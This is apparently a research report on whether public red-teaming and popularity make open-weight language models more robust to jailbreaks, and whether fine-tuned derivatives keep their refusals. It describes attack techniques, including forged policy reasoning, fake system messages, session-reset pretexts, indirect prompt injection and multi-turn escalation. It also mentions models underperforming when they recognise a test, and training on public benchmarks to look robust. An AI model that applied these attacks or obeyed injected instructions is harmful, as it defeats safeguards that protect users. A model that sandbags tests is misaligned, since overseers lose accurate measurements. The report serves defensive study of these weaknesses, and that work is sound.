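*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by the prize-winner ndurner, describes the competition's closing event. ndurner's favourite entry, by Charles Ye and a teammate, added invented reasoning to the user's message, such as a note that company policy lets anyone with a lucky coin receive restricted information. The model then tended to treat the invented policy as real. To find out why, the team trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognise which part of a conversation a piece of text came from.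 The classifier labelled the forged note as the model's own reasoning about policy.

This is a better example of what open weights can add than the OLMo contest. Anybody could have found the lucky-coin trick through a chat window, but the team needed the model's activations to investigate why it worked. Knowing why an attack works can help a developer fix the whole class of attacks, for instance by training the model to distinguish its own reasoning from user text written in the same style.

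Among the other entries, ndurner's own work included ways to get round refusals through social context, leaks from documents given to the model, and poor performance when the model recognised a test. In another entry, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for weaknesses with an automated tool, described five kinds of failure and showed that attackers could exploit them with severe consequences.

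The public record supports the claim that the contest found new flaws, but offers much less evidence that they were fixed. OpenAI said at the launch that "every new issue found can become a reusable test" and that new exploits would inspire stronger defences. Weedon asked for a public account of which findings led to changes, and warned that without one it would be hard to tell real safety work from "accountability theater". ndurner's report on the closing event describes the entries, but mentions no new weights for gpt-oss-20b, no later model trained on the findings and no finished test set. OpenAI may have used the results internally, so it remains unclear whether the contest made any model safer.

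The lucky-coin attack also worked on o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI could repair for all its customers at once. Attacks on an open model may therefore benefit a closed model's customers first.

OpenAI's timing also made repairs harder. Maillart and colleagues found that a new bounty gets most of its reports in the first few weeks. It makes little difference for a hosted model whether those weeks fall before or after release, but a developer who runs the contest before releasing an open-weight model can still change the weights that everybody will download. OpenAI would have had to give participants private access and delay the release, but it could have used what they found.

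### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

The largest of the contests tested 22 models from eight companies, including the open-weight developers Meta and Mistral. Several of the models had not yet been released. The company Gray Swan ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the full results.

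Participants attacked AI agents in 44 simulated jobs without knowing which model they were talking to. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could access 100 patients' records but was told to discuss only the current patient, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's record. In another, the attacker had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. An automated judge assessed each attack first, and human experts could hear appeals.

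Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario it faced. On average, direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, and indirect prompt injections, hidden in material such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1 per cent. Both rates are higher than the 3.4 per cent of individual attempts that succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million), probably because a session could include several attempts.

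Many of the 62,000 successful attacks used the same few tricks, such as adding a fake system message that changed one rule, inventing reasoning in which the model had already approved the request, or pretending that a new session had begun, so they exposed far fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses. With only small changes, a single prompt made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58 per cent of the scenarios and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in 33 per cent. If developers can block each trick as a whole, the contest gave them a manageable list to work on.

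The researchers turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark. They tested 19 models on it, including two that hadn't been in the contest, and most had failed in nearly every scenario after ten attempts at each. They planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to stop developers from training on the known attacks and attackers from misusing them.

The contest therefore changed how researchers test models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports no repairs, nor whether the developers of the unreleased models changed them in response. A developer could have trained a model on the successful attacks and invited the same people back to attack the new version. Without that second round, nobody can tell how much the contest helped reduce the attackers' success.

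### Do successful attacks run out?

Gray Swan held a follow-up contest on indirect prompt injection, in which attackers also had to keep the agent's reply from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. If people were using up a limited supply of flaws, the line should have flattened, as it did in the HackerOne programmes. At first sight, this suggests that models have an endless supply of flaws.

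But bug bounties and contests count different things. A software bounty usually pays only the first person to report a bug, and the company then tries to fix it. In the contest, the models didn't improve as people attacked them. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who found a good trick could keep scoring by slightly changing the wording. Dziemian and colleagues saw the line steepen for some models, apparently when somebody discovered an effective strategy that people then reused. One would expect a straight line even if each model had only a few weaknesses that nobody repaired.

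The number of distinct strategies would be more informative. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, with some overlap. One participant submitted all 63 of the nearly identical successes that used a template telling the agent it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. That template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five most widely successful templates each came from a single person. A large crowd may matter mainly because it is more likely to include a few such people, which is close to Raymond's original explanation of Linus's law.

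Dziemian and colleagues plotted successful attacks over time rather than new strategies, so their graph doesn't show whether the attackers were running out of ideas. They also found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded. This is a weak test of the popularity hypothesis, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and nobody had a chance to repair the models between attacks.

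The contest got information to people who could act on it. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which describes the results as useful for measuring how robust current models are and for improving future security evaluations. Better evaluations can lead to repairs if someone acts on the results.

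Publication exposed the open-weight models more than the closed ones. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen and on none of the closed models, and kept the attacks on closed models private. This was a reasonable way to let outsiders study real attacks without endangering the customers of large AI companies. Alibaba, which the paper does not name as a partner, can use the 95 attacks to train a later version of Qwen. But attackers can use them to hijack agents that run on the existing version, and Rescorla's doubt about publishing flaws applies fully when users have no patch to install.

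Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks. The attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Developers can evidently make a later model resist many old attacks. But the study doesn't link the improvement to any public contest, and both models are closed.

### One report for many developers

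A person who finds a serious jailbreak and wants to report it may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers were unaware of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between seven and 53 questions, used incompatible categories and often left out questions about details a developer would need, such as the exact model version. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

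Sharing reports between developers was a bigger gap. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect their models. A finder who wants to warn every developer has to fill in a separate form for each one. In the Gray Swan results, between 44 and 81 per cent of the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the follow-up, also worked on each of the other models. A report sent only to Anthropic could therefore have helped the eight other developers whose models were in the contest, if it had been shared with them.

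Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one machine-readable report in a standard format. It has six required questions and as many as 30 in total, depending on the flaw. The finder can download the report and keep it private, or send it at once to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and AI incident databases. The system suggests recipients based on which model has the flaw. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design it, as did Hugging Face.

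The strongest argument for the scheme is that it targets underreporting, which having more people look for flaws doesn't fix. In the invented example from the first section, half of the known flaws went unreported. If a shared form raised the share of reported flaws from 50 to 75 per cent, and nothing else changed, the reduction in exposure would also rise by half, from about 3 per cent to almost 5. The gain is small because people still have to repair the flaws and install the repairs.

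After security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws, Longpre and colleagues removed sources of confusion. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster checking or more repairs. Making reports easier to send could make matters worse if it multiplies the sort of submissions that overwhelmed Google. The standard format should help reviewers sort submissions, but they will still have to check whether a well-written report describes a real flaw. A shared system could also leak unrepaired flaws to attackers. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not storing the reports centrally.

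For open-weight models, much depends on who receives a flaw report. A report about a flaw in Llama can reach Meta, but somebody has to work out which of the thousands of models made from Llama inherited the flaw, and many of their makers have no security contact. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. Hugging Face would be an obvious partner because it hosts many of these derivatives and often records which model each came from. It could at least warn their makers and users if somebody first tested which derivatives still had the flaw.

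## Are widely used open models in fact harder to attack?

Newer language models are often harder to jailbreak than older ones, but the improvement is much clearer for closed models than for the open-weight models that people download most. If attention from attackers makes a model family more robust, each new version of a popular family should be harder to attack than the last, and popular models should resist attacks better than less popular models of about the same age.

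### Newer models against older ones

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. It applied each method to 60 harmful questions in six categories, such as violence and self-harm. The attacks succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly when compared within the same model family.

They also defined success unusually strictly. The model had to understand the harmful request and answer it completely, so agreeing to help and then going off topic didn't count. The automated judge they used for this comparison matched human labels on 95 per cent of 330 test responses, while eight judges from earlier papers matched on between 29 and 81 per cent. Attack success rates from papers with different judges can therefore differ a great deal even when the models behave the same.

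The downward trend may be partly due to the choice of prompts. Huang and colleagues generated them with the help of Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, and don't seem to have adapted them to each of the 12 targets. Newer models may have resisted some attacks because the attacks suited a different model. Both families are very widely used, so the study doesn't compare them with a little-used one.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, covered more developers. It ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set from early 2024. It repeated the attacks on most of the models with new requests chosen to overlap as little as possible with HarmBench. The table shows the average success rate across the 13 attacks.

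| Model | Weights | HarmBench requests | New requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Older models* | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 59% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 57% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 42% | 36% |
| *Newer models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Closed | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 24% | Not tested |
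| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 23% | 22% |
| o1-mini | Closed | 17% | 26% |

The newer closed models resisted attacks far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two newer open models did no better than the older ones, although both come from popular families. There is little sign in Qwen3 that Alibaba learned from attacks on earlier Qwen models.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the newer open models. They are at least 29 times as large as the older open ones, and Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resist a complicated jailbreak only because they can't follow its instructions. Some of the closed models also have external filters.

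One of the 13 attacks, LLM-Adaptive, tests more directly whether developers repair published flaws. Published in 2024, it searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", after which the model tends to continue helpfully. On HarmBench it worked at least 91 per cent of the time on all four older models and at most 5 per cent of the time on the four newer closed ones. But it worked 99 per cent of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 95 per cent on Qwen3 235B, which Alibaba released in 2025. A very popular model family therefore still had this flaw a generation after outsiders had described it publicly.

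Secrecy may explain some of the closed models' resistance. This type of attack uses signals such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. Anyone running an open model can see these signals, but a hosted service can hide them.

### Had the newer models seen the test?

HarmBench is public, so developers could have trained their models to refuse its requests. The results for Qwen2.5-Max are suspicious. The success rate of the LLM-Adaptive attack rose from 0 with HarmBench requests to 74 per cent with the new ones, and that of ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside an innocent-looking task, from 0 to 66 per cent. Either training on HarmBench or a filter that recognised well-known requests would explain these jumps. The average success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed.

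Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on HarmBench to see how much exposure to the test could help. The average attack success rate fell from 60 to 32 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the two best new models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that exposure can't explain all of the newer models' advantage. But fine-tuning closed 28 of the 40 points between the old models and those two, so exposure could explain most of it.

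Fine-tuning also appeared to reduce the success rate on the new requests, from 59 to 33 per cent, but the published table probably contains a copying error. For all 13 attacks, the figures for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench. The result needs to be checked before anyone relies on it. If it is correct, it would support public scrutiny, because it would suggest that a developer who trains on known attacks gains some protection against others.

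### Large differences between models of similar age

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 open and closed models under the same conditions, which avoids detection bias. It scored each model's jailbreak robustness from 0 to 100 by averaging three tests. One uses tricks such as role play, another puts the request into code, and the third, PAIR, has a second language model keep rewriting the prompt. All three start from harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public set from 2023.

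The table also gives each model's score for avoiding unnecessary refusals. A higher score means that it refused fewer harmless requests.

| Model | Weights | Jailbreak robustness | Avoiding unnecessary refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 91.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 73.6 | 85.3 |
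| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| Phi-4 | Open | 56.8 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 51.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 47.8 | 94.0 |

An open-weight model can evidently do as well as a closed one on these tests. The five Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion or more weights all scored between 98.6 and 99.5. This looks like a big improvement on Qwen3 235B. The survey by Xu and colleagues included versions of two of the same tests, and in it PAIR succeeded against that model 80 per cent of the time and coded requests succeeded 50 per cent of the time.

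But public attention to the Qwen family can't explain why its two smallest new models did so much worse. Qwen3.5 2B scored 62.8, compared with 98.6 for the 4B version. Deniz and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 4 billion weights to learn complex safety behaviour. The test may also have favoured models that reason at length. It cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that point can't give a harmful answer. But DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length and did badly, so the limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

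Other popular families show no steady improvement. Google's Gemma models of about 30 billion weights scored 67.0 in the second generation, 48.0 in the third and 73.6 in the fourth. Among Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4, Llama 3.3 70B 47.8 and Llama 4 56.4. Attackers had years to practise on Llama models, but Llama 4 resisted these old public attacks only about half the time.

Some of the most robust models are more likely to refuse harmless requests. Across the models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.39. A developer can make a model more robust by making it more cautious, without fixing any flaw that outsiders have reported.

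### Why a fixed set of attacks can flatter a model

Suppose 50 tricks work on a model, and a public test uses the ten best known. If the developer trains the model to resist those ten, the attack success rate on the test falls from 100 per cent to zero. The other 40 tricks still work, and a real attacker who fails with one trick will try another.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cisco, shows how much this can change the results. It tested eight open-weight models, first with 1,024 single prompts each and then with whole conversations led by an attacking model. The attacking model might start with harmless questions and gradually ask for more, or reframe a request after a refusal. Cisco sells AI security products and used one in the tests, so it had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but the comparison between single prompts and conversations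 is still informative.

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Attacks succeeded 1.7 to 8.5 times as often in conversations as with single prompts, slightly less than the "2× to 10×" that Cisco advertises. The ranking of the models also changed: Qwen3 32B looked a little safer than Gemma 3 1B with single prompts, but in conversations attacks succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Gemma.

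Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's good result to Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma 3 1B is also by far the smallest of the eight models, so it may simply have been bad at following the longer attacks. In aiXamine, the larger Gemma 3 models all scored below 50 for jailbreak robustness.

Chang and colleagues also describe a study by Milad Nasr and others that tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Fixed attacks often had success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

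Attacks can also succeed less often when researchers reuse prompts written for another model, which can make the new target look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues created prompts on four models and tried them on three others. LLM-Adaptive kept less than half of its original success rate on average, and another method, GPTFuzzer, kept less than a third. PAIR, however, worked better on the new targets, probably because some of the original models were better defended.

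aiXamine does include one adaptive test, PAIR, and Qwen3.5 27B resisted it at least 98.5 per cent of the time, since its average over three tests was 99.5. That is better evidence than a high score on fixed prompts alone. But PAIR has been public since 2023, so a developer can train against the kinds of prompts it produces. A skilled person looking for a new trick would be a harder test.

### What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

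A success rate is a poor measure of how much work an attacker must do to find one reliable method. Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated this effort for four closed models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They tested requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of these areas.

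The researchers assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, such as a false claim of authority, a made-up technical manual with a missing chapter, or text in an unusual encoding. These can form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts chose.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
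| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues could estimate only a minimum cost of breaking the two models with no universal jailbreaks. They conclude that the cost varies by a factor of more than a hundred across the four models.

All four developers could read the same published attacks. Timm and colleagues say the developers of the weak models could have prevented these failures with publicly described defences that competitors already use. Publishing an attack evidently doesn't ensure that developers defend against it. The recommended defences also rely heavily on separate filters that screen the user's input, the model's reasoning and its answer, and people who download the weights can leave these filters out.

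Timm and colleagues rebuilt the tricks they found online because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. If they are right, publication leads to some repairs, but many of these block only the known wording and not the underlying trick. The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 also suggests narrow repairs. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the older model and none on the newer one, but in every other area they found about as many or more on the newer model.

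The test left out adaptive attacks, so a more determined attacker might still get past Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Setting downloads beside the scores

To test the hypothesis across open models, we need to know how popular each one is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's complete download records. To reduce the effect of automated downloads, it counts at most one download per user per day, and only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

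By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was the most popular of the models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.8 per cent of downloads. DeepSeek-V3 had 1.0 per cent. The table lists these shares and the download figures given earlier in this report for other models, alongside the robustness results.

| Model or family | Sign of popularity | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% of downloads of new models | 51.8 out of 100 in aiXamine |
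| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0% of downloads of new models | 62% of attacks succeeded in the survey |
| gpt-oss-120b | Over 3 million downloads a month | 91.9 in aiXamine |
| Qwen family | 942 million downloads by March 2026 | Qwen3 235B: 62% of attacks succeeded in the survey; Qwen3.5: 54.5 to 99.5 in aiXamine |
| Llama family | About half as many as Qwen | 47.8 to 67.6 in aiXamine |

The table can't show whether popularity correlates with robustness. Only the two DeepSeek models have popularity figures from the same measure, which is too few to establish a correlation, and their robustness scores come from different tests. The table does show that a model can be extremely popular and still easy to jailbreak. It has no figures for obscure base models, so we can't tell from it whether they are even easier to jailbreak.

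Different measures of popularity can also rank models differently. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found a correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes. Popular models also had longer documentation and more code examples. A developer who documents a model carefully may also do more safety work, though none of the study's 31 features measured such work.

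### Did scrutiny cause the gains?

The weights of an open model don't change after release, so any robustness it has on its first day must come from earlier work. gpt-oss-120b did well in aiXamine, but the public couldn't attack its weights before OpenAI published them. OpenAI may have learned from people who attacked its closed models. In that case, public scrutiny helped, but it didn't require open weights.

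Developers' priorities are a simpler explanation for many of the differences. Chang and colleagues note that the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security. The four models that did worst in conversations were one from each of these companies and Llama 3.3 from Meta, which tells developers to tailor safety to their own uses. Deniz and colleagues similarly conclude that, above about 4 billion weights, safety training matters more than size.

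Greater capability can make a model either harder or easier to attack. A more capable model can understand a safety rule well enough to apply it to an unfamiliar request, but it can also follow a complicated jailbreak that would confuse a weaker model. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were highly capable for their time, yet most of the attacks in the survey succeeded against them.

A model's familiarity with public tests is harder to separate from the effect of public scrutiny, because outsiders wrote many of the tests, and a developer who trains on published jailbreaks is using the public's work. This training makes users much safer only if the model also learns to resist attacks it wasn't trained on.

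Developers say little about which outside findings they use. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that the best newer models are robust because of training to reason about safety rules before answering, outside red-teaming, and several layers of defence. They cite documents from OpenAI and Anthropic for the red-teaming, but a company can also hire outside red teams before release, without making the weights public. OpenAI said that public findings from its gpt-oss contest could become reusable tests, but it didn't say that any of them were used to train a later model.

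### A study that could separate the causes

A developer could measure the effect of public reports by receiving only some of them. Suppose outsiders attack an open-weight model and an independent group sorts the successful attacks into 40 classes. The group gives 20 randomly chosen classes to the developer, who uses them to train the next version. New testers, who don't know which classes the developer saw, then write fresh adaptive attacks for all 40 and try them on both versions.

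Suppose attacks from the disclosed classes succeed 50 per cent of the time on the old version and 15 per cent on the new one, while the success rate for the withheld classes falls from 50 to 35 per cent. The 15-point fall in the withheld classes could come from greater capability, more safety training or familiarity with public tests. The rate for the disclosed classes fell by 35 points, and the extra 20 points are the effect of the reports.

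Training on one class may also protect against similar ones, which would make the reports look less useful than they were. The group could reduce this problem by keeping closely related classes together when it divides them. It should also test the model on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly robust. The group would have to report the most dangerous flaws to the developer at once, and the other withheld classes as soon as the test ended.

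Forty classes would be enough to detect only a large effect. If the change in success rate had a standard deviation of 25 points across classes, the difference between the two groups of 20 would have a standard error of about 8 points. A 20-point effect would probably be detectable, but several developers would need to run the same study to distinguish a 5-point effect from chance.

This experiment would show whether reports help, but not whether popularity brings in useful reports. To test the effect of extra attention, a funder could take 40 similar open models whose developers plan a new version, choose 20 at random, and pay people to attack those 20 and report what they find. Testers would later attack all 40 successors with equal effort. If the two groups of successors were equally hard to attack, that would be strong evidence against the popularity hypothesis.

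## Do little-known derivatives keep the defences of the model they came from?

The robustness scores so far are for models as their developers released them, but many people run derivatives. A derivative starts from the base model's weights, but modifying it may weaken the defences it would otherwise inherit. This could explain why little-known derivatives are vulnerable, instead of the lack of attackers proposed in the second hypothesis.

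### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained language models on ordinary, harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to almost none of the test requests. After only 100 examples, they gave harmful answers up to 85.7 per cent of the time. Their general ability suffered much less, with accuracy on science questions falling by about 10 per cent.

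Other researchers had suggested that a few unusual training examples weaken a model's refusals by pulling its weights away from what safety training taught. Guo and colleagues compared examples that conflicted strongly with safety training, examples that hardly conflicted with it, and random ones. All three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree, so a developer who removed the most conflicting examples would still have ended up with a model that refused less.

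Guo and colleagues think that a model learns to recognise harmful requests in its first round of training, and that safety training mainly connects this recognition to a refusal. The connection depends on a few directions in the model's last layers, and a small change there can break it. To check this, they measured whether the model favoured words of refusal or agreement at each layer. After the harmless training, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for agreement grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying activations from one version of the model into the other showed that the last layers controlled whether it refused.

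If the model still recognises harm, its refusals should be easy to restore. A few safety examples did restore them. Even without changes to the weights, starting each answer with a stock refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50 per cent.

Preventing the loss is harder. Training only a small adapter helped when there was little new data, but the protection weakened as the data grew. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) suggests why precautions fail. Training on an unrelated task may start in a direction that doesn't affect safety, then curve towards directions that do. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals last longer when the original safety data differ from the later training data. A developer who releases weights can't ensure this, because many other people will choose the later data.

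A few harmful examples do more consistent damage. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained two models on ten of them, and attacks then succeeded between 67.5 and 75 per cent of the time. Someone assembling a large dataset from the web could include ten by accident. Asif and Amiri's own training method, which penalises changes along the directions linked to refusal, kept the success rate of attacks at 3 per cent or below. But the models also learned less from their new training, and one scored 67 per cent on a mathematics test instead of 76.

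### An audit of published derivatives

These experiments show that harmless training can weaken refusals, but not how often this happens in published models. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited derivatives that others had uploaded to Hugging Face.

In January 2026, Han and Takahashi began with a census of text models with 1 to 2 billion weights released since September 2024. They then collected 2,688 derivatives of the four models with the most fine-tuned versions. A keyword search of the documentation reduced these to 1,298. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, the training method, the data and any safety measures or intentions. Only 147 cards covered safety. From the better-documented models, they picked a varied set by hand and kept two groups for the main test: eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of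 Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

They gave each model four scores from 0 to 100, based on 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts in all:

- Safety is higher if the model refuses harmful requests and resists a fixed set of jailbreaks and prompt injections.
- Cyber is higher if it refuses to help with cyberattacks.
- Excess is higher if it answers harmless requests that merely look suspicious.
- General measures knowledge and reasoning.

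Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. The table shows how far each model's score was above or below that of the safety-trained base.

| Model | Made for | Safety | Cyber | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama-3.2-1B group* | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Version before safety training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
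| Instruct-v2-FC | Operating other software | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Operating other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| *Qwen3-1.7B group* | | | | |
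| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Screening conversations | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Operating other software | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

The Llama base scored 55.8 for safety, and its eight relatives scored 4.9 points less on average:

(17.5 + 14.2 + 5.7 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.9 + 1.1 − 6.2) ÷ 8 = 4.9

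The model with the largest loss is the version of Llama-3.2-1B from before Meta's safety training. It never had the defences that this training adds, so its result is not evidence of whether derivatives keep them. Excluding this model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

Even this figure may be too high. Han and Takahashi also measured how far the weights in one middle layer of each model differed from those of the safety-trained base. The difference was 18.3 per cent for the version before safety training, and exactly the same for Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct. For the other five models, it was between 0.9 and 3.8 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct also started from the earlier version, which the search for derivatives also covered. The other five lost only 0.9 points on average.

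If so, Aegis-SFT-DPO started without its defences rather than losing them in training, and its maker's content-safety data recovered only 3 of the 17 missing points. That makes no difference to someone who downloads it, but it means its maker needed to start from the other version, since more careful fine-tuning wouldn't have helped.

The Qwen group gained an average of 0.7 points in safety, but this average includes a loss of 13.5 for Sushi-Coder and a gain of 18.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-FC. Qwen3-1.7B-FC also answered far fewer harmless requests, so it had probably become more reluctant to answer in general. All four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than their base.

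Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. The derivatives of an 8-billion-weight Llama gained 1.4 points of safety on average, while those of a 27-billion-weight Qwen lost 2.3. The clearest pattern across all four groups was that all four models made for writing code lost safety, by between 3.1 and 13.5 points, although one of them, code-instruct, may never have had much safety to lose.

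### How much can the audit tell us?

Some of the scores are hard to believe. Abliterated lost only 1.9 points, even though its maker had deliberately removed its refusals. Uncensored, an 8-billion-parameter Llama derivative, scored 3.8 points higher for safety than its base. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same opening instructions to refuse unsafe requests. This kept the comparison fair but may have hidden some of the damage, because people who download a model can leave such instructions out.

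The judges are another weakness. In the second part of the study, they rated about 276,000 answers and agreed unanimously on only 22.4 per cent. With two possible labels per question, three judges choosing at random would have agreed 25 per cent of the time. Safety scores are probably more reliable than cyber scores. When a fourth language model checked a sample, it agreed with the majority on 79 per cent of the answers to direct harmful requests but on only 52.5 per cent of those about cyberattacks. Even on direct requests, though, the judges counted a string of punctuation as a successful attack because it wasn't a refusal. Errors like these could easily explain an average loss of 3 points, or of 0.9, but are less likely to explain the losses of 13 points or more.

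We also can't learn much about obscure derivatives from the audit. Han and Takahashi looked for well-documented models and don't present their averages as estimates for Hugging Face as a whole. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on the site, of which only 14 per cent disclosed their training data. Most derivatives would therefore have had little chance of being audited. If makers who skip documentation also skip safety tests, these derivatives may be less safe than the audited ones. But Han and Takahashi found that safety notes in a model card were a poor guide to the results, so the difference may be small.

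The audit also did not compare popular derivatives with neglected ones made in the same way, which is needed to test the second hypothesis. Researchers could use the same census to pick 50 frequently downloaded and 50 rarely downloaded fine-tunes of one safety-trained base model, match them by purpose and training method, and attack all 100 with equal effort.

### Damage that English tests would miss

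Fine-tuning can weaken a model's defences in one language and barely change them in another. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it harmful requests and used an automated safety classifier to flag unsafe answers. The share of flagged answers rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent in Korean but did not detectably change in English. A company that tested its derivative only in English would have missed the increase in Korean.

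The Korean rate still rose to about 18 per cent without the Korean examples. Random changes of the same size had no detectable effect, so the rise wasn't just the result of disturbing the weights.

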